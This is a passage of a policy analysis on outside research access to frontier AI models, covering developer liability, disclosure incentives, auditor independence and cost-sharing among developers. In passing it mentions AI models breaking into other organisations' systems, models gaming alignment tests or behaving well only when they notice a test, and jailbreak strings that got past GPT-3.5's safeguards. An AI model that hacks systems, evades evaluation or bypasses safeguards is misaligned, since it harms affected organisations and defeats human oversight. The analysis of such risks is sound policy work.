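A duty is non-delegable when a company can pay someone else to do the work but remains liable for that person's negligence. American courts apply this rule to inherently dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some duties imposed by statute. If a court applied it to models without safeguards, the developer would lose most of the advantage in the table's first row. An injured patient would have a respectable argument for applying the rule to a model capable of shutting down a hospital, but the argument would be weak if a postdoctoral researcher were fine-tuning last year's model on customer-service data.

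A developer is also responsible for its own actions, no matter who vets the researchers. It decides which safeguards to remove. If the study runs on its servers, it can see the traffic and is often the only party that can stop the study. If someone warns it about a researcher, it has to respond.

Poor supervision of outsiders can be expensive, as Facebook's experience with Cambridge Analytica shows. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, collected data through a personality-quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. Because Facebook then let apps gather information about users' friends, Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, against Facebook's rules. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook.

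Facebook's rules forbade what Kogan did, but the FTC still took action against the company. Its complaint alleged that Facebook gave app developers access once they agreed to its policies, without screening them first, and that it enforced those policies unevenly.

Kogan's misconduct was only part of the reason for Facebook's $5 billion penalty. The FTC imposed the penalty because Facebook had violated a 2012 privacy order, and the case also covered its use of phone numbers and facial recognition. Kogan had gained access through the ordinary route for app developers rather than through a research program. An AI developer with no earlier order against it would be unlikely to face a comparable FTC penalty for a first offense.

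A competent broker might have turned Kogan away, but it couldn't have taken over Facebook's obligations under the FTC's 2012 order. The 2019 order required Facebook to supervise outside apps more closely and to cut off developers who failed to certify that they were following the company's rules. The FTC wanted Facebook to exercise more control, which is hard to reconcile with delegating all of the vetting.

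### Why intermediaries will want protection too

An intermediary that takes over vetting also takes over some of the legal risk. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval and sued the magazine's publisher, Hearst. A California appeals court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation go ahead because Hearst had encouraged shoppers to rely on its seal, but it refused to hold Hearst strictly liable.

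*Hanberry* doesn't fit a broker well because the injured patient never relied on the broker's approval of the researcher. The patient would have to argue that the broker had taken on a duty the developer owed to other people, a basis for liability that American courts also accept. An outside evaluator that publicly calls a model safe is closer to Hearst's position.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. After PIP collapsed in 2010, thousands of women sued TÜV. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants, but had to act if it saw evidence of a problem. The court left compensation to national law. That year, Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim, while a French court ordered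 TÜV to pay about 20,000 women €60 million in provisional compensation. In 2021 an appeals court in Paris found TÜV negligent, even though PIP had deceived it.

PIP's victims sued the certifier partly because the manufacturer was bankrupt. In frontier AI, the developer usually has the money, so plaintiffs would probably sue it first and add the intermediary if that helped their case. A developer can't expect them to sue a small nonprofit instead.

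A nonprofit broker still has to worry about rare, large judgments. If it approves forty projects a year and, purely for illustration, each has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a $50 million judgment, the expected cost is $5,000 per project, or $200,000 a year. A developer could easily pay that, but the broker couldn't survive a single such judgment. It would ask for insurance or a guarantee from the developer, and without either it would start to refuse the riskiest studies and the least familiar applicants, becoming as cautious as the developer it replaced.

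An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover someone else's losses. If an intermediary indemnifies a developer, someone who is harmed can still sue the developer and collect from it, because they never signed the contract. The developer then has to recover the money from the intermediary. Even METR, one of the better-funded candidates for the intermediary role, could owe more after one serious cyber incident than it has recently raised. With organisations of this size, the realistic arrangement is for the developer to indemnify the intermediary, which means the developer pays for the intermediary's mistakes as well as its own.

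Insurance could add outside money, but insurers are wary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. They urge governments to decide those requests quickly. Even a generous policy would usually exclude harm that the policyholder caused deliberately, and it often couldn't cover regulatory fines.

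Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who follow established practices, but in a form that doesn't create a "liability gap". Such a gap would open if the law protected the intermediary from suits and the developer could avoid liability by citing the intermediary's approval. An injured person could then sue only the researcher.

### Outside findings as evidence

Outside research can also increase a developer's legal exposure by creating a record of what the company knew. Before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and can subpoena documents from outsiders. A confidentiality clause between a developer and an evaluator doesn't prevent this, though a judge may limit who sees the documents. A developer with a redaction right can keep a paragraph out of the published report, but the plaintiff's lawyers may still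 obtain the draft and the email requesting the cut.

A law firm's involvement may do little to protect an investigator's report from disclosure, as Capital One found. In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank, and its lawyers hired the security consultant Mandiant to investigate. When customers suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report, Capital One argued that the law protected it from disclosure because Mandiant had written it for the litigation.

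In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's investigation report, and a district judge upheld the order. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for the same kind of work and had first paid for the investigation from a budget for business expenses. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The magistrate judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even if nobody had sued.

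Most outside studies of AI models would have an even weaker claim to protection, since developers arrange them for safety reasons and often announce them. After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers, and a court largely protected the second. A developer could do the same, but if it keeps a report secret to preserve this protection, it can't also use the report to reassure the public.

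Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was facing a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm. An outside study showing that OpenAI had known about the behavior behind these claims would help the plaintiffs.

Inviting fewer researchers is legally risky, even though a cautious lawyer might recommend it, because a court can also hold a company responsible for what it should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. A developer that never checked whether its model could break into hospital computer systems might face the same reasoning, especially if its competitors had run such checks and published them. Under the EU directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the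 company fails to comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence.

Records can also help a developer defend itself. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down, before any test with reduced safeguards, what risks they considered, how they would contain the model and who approved the plan. A company with these records can argue that it took the danger seriously.

Findings create the most legal risk when the developer doesn't act on them. A plaintiff can then show that the company knew of a danger and carried on, which may justify punitive damages on top of compensation. Such evidence can also come from inside the company. OpenAI's own staff had seen a warning sign before the Hugging Face attack, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked the company to preserve documents about that incident. An outside study puts the evidence in a record that the developer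 doesn't control, written by someone a jury may find more believable than the company.

### Contract terms that decide the value of delegation

Delegation mainly protects a developer against the claim that it admitted the wrong researcher. Even that protection depends on the contract and on whether both sides follow it. The developer should keep evidence that it checked the intermediary's competence and rechecked it from time to time, because a university's name on a form doesn't show that it did.

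The contract also has to specify who monitors the researcher's use of the model, and it should require each side to pass on warnings immediately. A technical safe harbor that barred the developer from ever suspending an approved researcher would create legal risk if the developer saw an attack under way and waited for a panel to decide. Longpre and colleagues' sample scheme lets a company that still has concerns about a registered researcher suspend the account before contacting the institution.

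The more of the work a company controls, the more readily a court will hold it responsible for using that control carelessly. But giving up all control over a dangerous model to look uninvolved would probably seem careless in itself. A developer is better off letting the broker choose the researchers and keeping the safeguards that only the developer can operate, such as network limits and an emergency shutoff.

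Under a workable financial arrangement, the intermediary would cover losses from its own carelessness up to its insurance limit, and the developer would pay the premium and cover the rest. The intermediary should lose this protection if it knowingly approves someone dangerous. The developer should also have to respond to each serious finding in writing by a set date, so that the record includes a response as well as a warning.

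With terms like these, a developer could probably defend itself well if an approved researcher misused an older model that still had most of its safeguards. If the researcher had a frontier model without safeguards, the patient would have strong claims against the developer no matter who vetted him. Legal protection is therefore a weak reason to use an intermediary for the deepest kinds of access, unless a statute grants a safe harbor to developers that use one.

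## When outside findings make safety claims believable

Credibility may be a better reason than legal protection to let outsiders in. People discount a developer's claim that its own model is safe because the developer has an interest in the answer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* covers a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers partly accept this point. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, but only in what it calls appropriate contexts.

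### Why silence should give a company away

Economists have argued that good companies will volunteer evidence about themselves and that the rest will have to follow. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but can't lie, because the buyer can check what he says. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is left out, so the salesman may as well show everything. Sanford Grossman published much the same result that year.

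Suppose that AI developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer knows its own score and could prove it for free by inviting an outside study. If none does, the public can only assume that each developer is average, at 50. Every developer above 50 therefore gains by proving its score. Once they have done so, the remaining developers all lie between 0 and 50, and the public rates them at 25. Those above 25 then gain by proving their scores too, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5. Economists call this process unraveling, and it continues until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain.

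Markets often don't work this way, so a law requiring outside studies may be needed. Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed the research in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* and concluded that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets. Highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings, while average ones don't. Most restaurants didn't show customers their hygiene reports until regulators made them. In 1998 the US restaurant industry's trade association fought a plan to make every restaurant in Los Angeles County display its grade. It would have had little reason to do so if customers already assumed that restaurants that didn't show their reports were dirty.

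### How developers can afford to stay silent

Milgrom's result depends on the buyer knowing when the salesman is holding something back. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when the buyer can't tell, a seller with bad news can gain by staying silent. Suppose 75 of 100 developers have had a study done, 25 haven't, and outsiders can't tell which are which. The 25 without a study have an average score of 50. Of the other 75, the 25 that scored below 33 withhold their results, and their average is about 17. The public therefore sees 50 silent developers and rates them all at 33, halfway between 50 and 17. A developer that scored 20 is rated higher if it stays silent than if it publishes. Even if 96 of the 100 had done a study, any developer that scored below about 17 would still gain by staying silent.

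Frontier AI fits this case closely, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but says that nobody outside the labs could have discovered or verified what had happened. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face had noticed the break-in to its own systems. Developers don't always know their own results either. Anthropic found the three break-ins by its models only by searching old test runs.

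A developer that expects a mixed result would therefore prefer to commission a study quietly and decide later whether to publish it. Announcing the study first removes that option, because people will notice if no report appears. It also sets a precedent for later studies. Dranove and Jin describe a theory in which a company withholds a good result because it fears having to publish the next one, which may be worse.

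Who initiates a study also matters. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out in *Certification and Market Transparency* that a missing certificate counts against a seller only when sellers buy the certification. If METR picks an open-weight model to study, the models it didn't pick look no worse. Even when a developer invites the evaluator, the lack of a report might only mean that the evaluator was busy. A developer's decision to join an access broker would be easier to interpret, since the developer would have to commit before anyone knew what the researchers would find.

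Developers also stay silent because being studied is a burden. Suppose that burden is equivalent to losing 20 points. A developer with a safety score of 40 then breaks even. If it proves its score, it keeps 20 after the loss, and if it stays silent, the public assumes it has the average score of developers between 0 and 40, which is also 20. All the developers below 40 stay silent, and the public can't tell one at 35 from one at 5. The evaluator's fee, if there is one, is probably a small part of the burden compared with staff time, the risk of delaying a release, and the secrets an evaluator sees. Those secrets may be worth most at the strongest companies, so a silent developer isn't necessarily careless.

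A good result can also alert customers to a danger they hadn't thought about. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise long-term harm, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful than others. Similarly, a developer that proves its model deceives users less often than its rivals' models do also tells customers that models deceive users.

Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier can earn more by being vague. If a single certifier reports exact scores for a flat fee, the weaker developers won't pay, and it earns the most by charging 25 points and serving the top half of the market, for an average of 12.5 per developer. Suppose it sells every applicant the same stamp instead, and the public assumes that a developer without the stamp scores zero and one with it scores the average of 50. Every developer will then pay up to 50, including one whose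 true score is 90. The public learns nothing from a stamp that every developer has, but the certifier earns four times as much as it would by reporting exact scores.

METR and Apollo don't sell certifications, but even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to want another invitation, and a mild general conclusion is easier to agree on than a number. Competition between evaluators might not fix this. Dranove and Jin find that it can push certifiers toward more informative grades but can also let companies shop around for the best grade. Published ratings can then be too favorable even if every certifier is honest, because companies publish only their best ratings. Some US garages that test car emissions may pass cars that should fail because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both went back to Apollo after bad results, which is some evidence against this kind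 of shopping in frontier AI.

A developer can also choose which subjects it lets outsiders study. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. Safety has many parts, and few customers will read a report on each. A developer could invite a study of biological risk, where it expects to do well, and put off a study of its internal monitoring.

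### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Most of these problems come from who chooses the outsider, who pays and who checks the work. Researchers have tested changes to all three in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 its High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire an outside firm to audit them every year. By 2009 the plants, the auditors and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would often have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

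In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules for two years, while another 240 stayed under the old rules.

| | Old rules | New rules | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random | The developer usually invites an evaluator |
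| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees | Varies; METR takes no fee, and OpenAI offers to pay its assessors |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | No routine checks |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | Reputation |

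The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit for nearly three-quarters of the plants, when only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

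The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the drop is unlikely to have come from the new system attracting better auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% where a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants changed their behavior in response to honest reports if they had reason to fear that the regulator would act on them. Duflo and colleagues put the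 fall in pollution at 28% and report that Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The experiment changed everything in the table at once, so it can't show which change mattered most, though auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. For frontier AI, the main lesson is that METR's refusal to take fees fixes only part of the problem, because the developer still decides whether to invite METR back.

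Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes copying another part of the Gujarat system. Frontier companies would pay into a common assessment fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would weaken the link between an evaluator and any one company. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so if it also chose the evaluators, the developers would collectively be choosing who assesses them.

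### Turning access into evidence

Gujarat's auditors had a great advantage over AI evaluators because everyone agreed on how to measure smoke. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model can do well on a company's alignment tests because it learned during training to game them.

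Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared soon after the September pledges and considers how to make the results of this access useful. An evaluator with a desk, a laptop and a staff badge can collect evidence but hasn't yet collected any. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. For example, if novices with a model's help score no better on a written test about pathogens, the evaluator has learned something about that test but much less about what the novices could do in a laboratory.

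Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model may behave well only when it notices a test. A clean result from a short study of its text is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Access isn't itself evidence, but Charnock and colleagues warn that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous.

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about what would make embedded studies credible. They were responding to calls for such studies from the heads of several AI companies. Signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and also staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would benefit from better terms. The letter sets out five conditions:

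- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
- **Several evaluators.** Each company embeds more than one organisation, across different risks, and lets them publish where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
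- **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish an evaluator for an unflattering result with a lawsuit, and the evaluator has funding that will survive one.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive customer data, and can talk to staff one to one.

Accenture would probably fail the first condition because of its partnership with Anthropic. The letter rightly rules out large conflicts of interest instead of only requiring evaluators to disclose them. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that disclosure can backfire, because people don't discount a conflicted adviser's advice enough and the adviser feels freer to exaggerate.

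The letter also points to AEF-1, a standard set of terms for this kind of work, and names METR's four-company study, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters. A shared standard helps with the problem Dye described, because if every evaluator reports against the same list, readers can see which item is missing and don't have to guess whether anyone asked for it.

### Why a believable study is a risky one

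A developer might reasonably refuse some of these terms, because the terms that make a good result believable also make a bad one more damaging. Suppose six of ten developers have safe models and four have models with a serious flaw. None of them knows which group it is in, and an outside evaluator would find every flaw. If developers can have any flaw cut from the report, all ten reports come out clean, and a reader who knows this still thinks each model has a 60% chance of being safe. If they can cut only half the flaws, eight reports come out clean, and a model with a clean report has a 75% chance of being safe. If they can't cut any, a clean report means the model is safe, but four of the ten developers get a damaging report.

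Under all three contracts, the reader's confidence in the ten models still averages 60%, so a developer with no special knowledge of its own model that only wants people to think well of it gains nothing, on average, from stricter terms. A developer gains if its own tests already make it confident of a clean report. It can also gain if an important customer must be very sure of a model before buying. A health service that buys only when it is 90% sure won't accept a report that leaves it 75% sure, so the developer has to risk the strict contract to have any chance of the sale.

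A bad report does more damage than lost sales, since regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers will read it too. Most of the letter's conditions add to this risk. Direct contact with the board means managers can't soften the news, and secure funding means the company can't threaten to end the evaluator's income.

Some protections for the developer do little harm to the credibility of outside findings. For example, the developer could have time to fix a flaw before publication, as long as the evaluator still reports the original flaw along with the fix. Letting the developer decide which findings are published does much more harm, because readers then have to wonder what was left out.

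METR's redacted report on Anthropic, which gave conclusions without most of the key evidence, falls somewhere in between. Readers who trust METR learn a good deal from it, but other readers have little evidence to check. Cotra objects to relying on such opaque judgment because nobody can develop safety standards from it. The AI Evaluator Forum letter also calls for releasing evidence along with findings.

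### Outside review as cover

Some critics suspect that developers want the appearance of scrutiny more than scrutiny itself. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A company can cite a narrow study in a sales pitch, or tell lawmakers that a new rule is unnecessary because independent experts already have access.

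The common argument that partial scrutiny is better than none holds for careful readers, who can give a narrow study the small weight it deserves, but it holds less well for people who see only that a company "works with independent evaluators". Dranove and Jin describe a model of credit ratings in which agencies are more likely to inflate their grades when more investors take them at face value. AI companies are similarly tempted to oversell a limited study.

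Gujarat's old audit system shows that bad scrutiny can leave people worse off than if they had no reports and stayed suspicious. Anyone who believed the system's reports would have thought that almost every plant met the particulate limit, when most didn't.

Frontier AI evaluators have a much better record than those auditors. They have repeatedly published results that embarrassed the companies that invited them, and partial access has sometimes led to more access, as it did for the Hugging Face investigators. So the reply is mostly right about the studies so far, but that doesn't mean they can replace regulation. The AI Evaluator Forum letter itself describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider oversight.

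A better test of the charge is whether companies change anything after a bad finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* takes this approach, using public evidence of how companies responded. That evidence can understate or overstate an evaluation's effect, since a company may fix a flaw quietly or present a change it had already planned as a response. An evaluator could settle some of these cases if its contract let it return after a few months, check what the company had done about each finding, and publicly correct any misleading account of its work.

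## Sharing the cost of vetting, and the problem of free-riding

Outside researchers cost a developer money before they find anything. Its staff have to verify the researchers' identities, agree contracts with their universities, help them when fine-tuning jobs crash and monitor how they use the model. If four developers each do this for many of the same academics, they repeat much of the work four times. An access broker could do the shared work once for all four.

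How much a broker saves depends on which work is really the same for every developer:

| Cost | What it pays for | Can developers share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and background checks | Confirming the applicant's name, employer, record and earlier research | Yes, if they accept one standard |
| Security checks | Reviewing her computer, her lab's network and who else could see the model's output | Mostly |
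| Legal agreements | Terms on confidentiality, publication and liability | Partly, through a common template, though each developer has different secrets |
| Technical support | Accounts, instructions and answers to questions | Only the basics, because each developer has its own systems |
| Monitoring | Watching for misuse and following up alerts | Very little while the model runs on the developer's servers |

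A broker can't do much about the cost of computing either. The $400,000 in API credits that the Hugging Face investigators used was almost certainly more than anyone spent on checking their backgrounds. (OpenAI's own cost was presumably below the retail price.)

Contracts may be the easiest place to cut costs. Brundage and colleagues say that developers typically grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts, so lawyers on both sides start again with each new partner. They recommend an accreditation program for auditors, with several tiers and specialty endorsements. A developer could then rely on a check someone else had already made.

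### When a pool is cheaper

Suppose that *n* developers each receive *a* applications a year. Each spends *F* on running a program, however many people apply, and *c* on vetting each applicant. A share *s* of each developer's applicants also apply to all the others, and the rest apply to only one. Separate programs cost

*n × (F + a × c)*

A pool vets each shared applicant once, which leaves it with *a × [n − s × (n − 1)]* people to check. It has its own fixed cost, *G*, and each developer still spends *k* on staff who deal with the pool and connect its researchers to the model. The total is

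*G + n × k + c × a × [n − s × (n − 1)]*

The following numbers are invented. Each developer gets 100 applicants, 40% of whom apply to every developer. Vetting costs $3,000 per person. A separate program has a fixed cost of $600,000. The pool has a fixed cost of $1.2 million, and each member also spends $200,000 on dealing with it.

| Developers | Separate programs | People the pool vets | Pool | Saving |
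|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80m | 160 | $2.08m | −$0.28m |
| 3 | $2.70m | 220 | $2.46m | $0.24m |
| 4 | $3.60m | 280 | $2.84m | $0.76m |
| 6 | $5.40m | 400 | $3.60m | $1.80m |

Two developers lose money by pooling because the pool's fixed cost is as large as their two fixed costs combined. Four developers save $760,000. A little over half of that saving comes from replacing four offices with one, so it would remain even if no researcher applied to more than one developer.

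The saving disappears if the developers don't trust the pool's vetting. If all four recheck every applicant at the usual $3,000, the pool costs $4.04 million, $440,000 more than four separate programs. The saving also disappears if the pool vets everyone to the standard of its most cautious member, at a cost above about $5,700 a person. A postdoc who wants to fine-tune last year's model would then go through checks meant for someone handling a model without safeguards. A pool can avoid this by using different tiers of vetting, as long as its members agree on which research belongs in which tier.

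The formula also assumes that every developer already runs a program. A developer without one would take on a new expense by joining the pool, $710,000 in the four-member case if the members split the cost equally. The researchers' findings would have to be worth that expense to the developer.

### Why developers may not pay

Much of what researchers find is useful to companies that paid nothing for it. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to develop strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude 2. Every developer could read the paper and start on a defense, including those whose models were not in the study. The weak result for Claude suggests that this benefit varies a lot between companies.

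Software companies have faced a similar free-riding problem. OpenSSL, free encryption software that much of the internet relied on, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. Within weeks, a dozen technology companies that could have afforded to contribute all along had each pledged at least $100,000 a year to support shared software of this kind.

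Companies also share a reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A few accidents caused much of the decline, especially the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Careful companies therefore suffer when a careless company has an accident, while their spending on safety also benefits the careless company. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) attributes the industry's difficulty in regulating itself to companies sharing the harm from one another's accidents.

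A small table can show the problem, again with invented numbers. Two developers can each spend $2 million a year on outside research. Every $2 million spent produces findings worth $1.5 million to each of them, no matter who paid.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gains $1m, B gains $1m | A loses $0.5m, B gains $1.5m |
| **A doesn't pay** | A gains $1.5m, B loses $0.5m | Neither gains anything |

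A is $500,000 better off not paying, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So neither pays, although both would gain $1 million if they both paid.

Real developers can avoid this outcome in ways the table leaves out. They face the same choice every year, so B has a reason to keep paying if it knows A can stop when B does. One developer may also be large enough to pay alone. If A has far more users and each $2 million of research is worth $2.5 million to it, A gains by paying even if B never does. King and Lenox take this point from the economist Mancur Olson and give the example of DuPont, a chemical company with so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it would join a common effort even if others free-rode.

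### Getting them to pay

Charging developers by size can make a shared program workable when equal fees would not. Suppose a program costs $3 million and is worth $2.6 million to a large developer and $1.3 million to a small one. With equal fees of $1.5 million, the small developer would lose $200,000, so it stays out. If the large one pays $2 million and the small one $1 million, both gain. They can also agree that nobody pays until both have signed. The small developer then can't free-ride, because the large one won't fund the program alone. This condition works less well with ten developers, since nine will probably go ahead without the smallest.

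Members-only benefits discourage free-riding only if they are worth more to a developer than what it gains by not paying, which is $500,000 in the table. These benefits might include early warning of a flaw or a vote on research topics. But a warning that goes only to members leaves users of non-members' models exposed for longer, which is hard to defend if the flaw helps people make weapons.

Vetting doesn't have this drawback. If a developer doesn't pay the broker, the broker doesn't check that developer's applicants, and nobody else is less safe as a result. Developers can free-ride on research findings but hardly at all on vetting, so it makes sense to pay for the two separately. A broker could charge developers for vetting, and a fund could pay for the research.

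A government could help by matching each developer's contribution to that fund. A could then pay $1 million instead of $2 million for the same research and would come out $500,000 ahead even if B paid nothing. But some of the public money would go to research that a large developer would have funded anyway.

Entry conditions address a different danger, that a careless company joins to look careful. But strict conditions also keep out the companies most likely to cause the next scandal. Expulsion is limited too, because a member expelled for not paying can still read the published papers. Nash similarly observes that trade associations' lobbying benefits companies that never join. She finds that associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. Frontier AI now seems to be such an industry.

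### What AI developers have pooled

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In June 2026 its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that it had those six members, which don't include xAI or any Chinese company. Member fees fund the Forum, and the members' representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

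The Frontier Model Forum already uses some of the remedies above. The Forum's *Membership* lists conditions of entry that include public guidelines for handling risks, evidence of support for third-party evaluations, and a commitment to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The three-year commitment makes it harder for a company to join for the publicity and leave before paying its share.

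The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, an average of $500,000 per member in the later year. METR raised more than 20 times that in six months of 2026. Since METR takes no fees for its assessments, developers are in a sense free-riding on its funders.

The AI Safety Fund, a joint research fund that developers set up in 2023, came to $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, so less than $3 million remains. The Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that managed the fund, announced in 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over its management. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

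The fund has at least judged research proposals on behalf of several developers at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund picked the 11 projects from over 100 proposals, including ones from Apollo Research, SecureBio and the University of Toronto. The fund invited proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025, which is too long a wait for a researcher who wants to study a developer's newest model.

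In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers took about a year to define its scope. Recipients can use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. In a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols and that this has helped them improve their models' security, but it gives no examples of those improvements.

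The agreement gives members something outsiders lack, which is a reason to pay. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes plans to extend it to other frontier companies and possibly to governments. Extending it would make the public safer but membership less valuable. The Forum already gives some of its work away. Anyone can use its new system for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is if a hacker uses it, and can comment on the system until December 21, 2026, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

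None of these arrangements gives outside researchers access to a model. The Forum admits only companies. The fund pays researchers, but a grantee who needs a closed model's activations still has to ask its developer. The agreement covers information shared between developers, and researchers aren't party to it. Developers have pooled money and warnings, which they can hand over in fixed amounts, but they still decide who gets access to their models.

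A newer plan comes closer to shared vetting. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises later reporting by The Information that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, and that it would certify outside auditors, among other tasks. A developer could then accept a certified evaluator without repeating every check, but individual academics would gain nothing directly.

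The companies had wanted a body with federal backing, but a draft executive order stalled. Li Jia (2026), also summarising The Information for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the group hadn't settled who could become a member and didn't expect to evaluate Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round. Some people in the industry feared that the body would raise a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially open-weight developers, to help set the standards.

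### What competition law allows

That fear is also a legal problem, because US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Splitting the cost of background checks is unlikely to violate that law, since it doesn't affect what any developer sells or charges. The legal risk is greater when a pool excludes someone.

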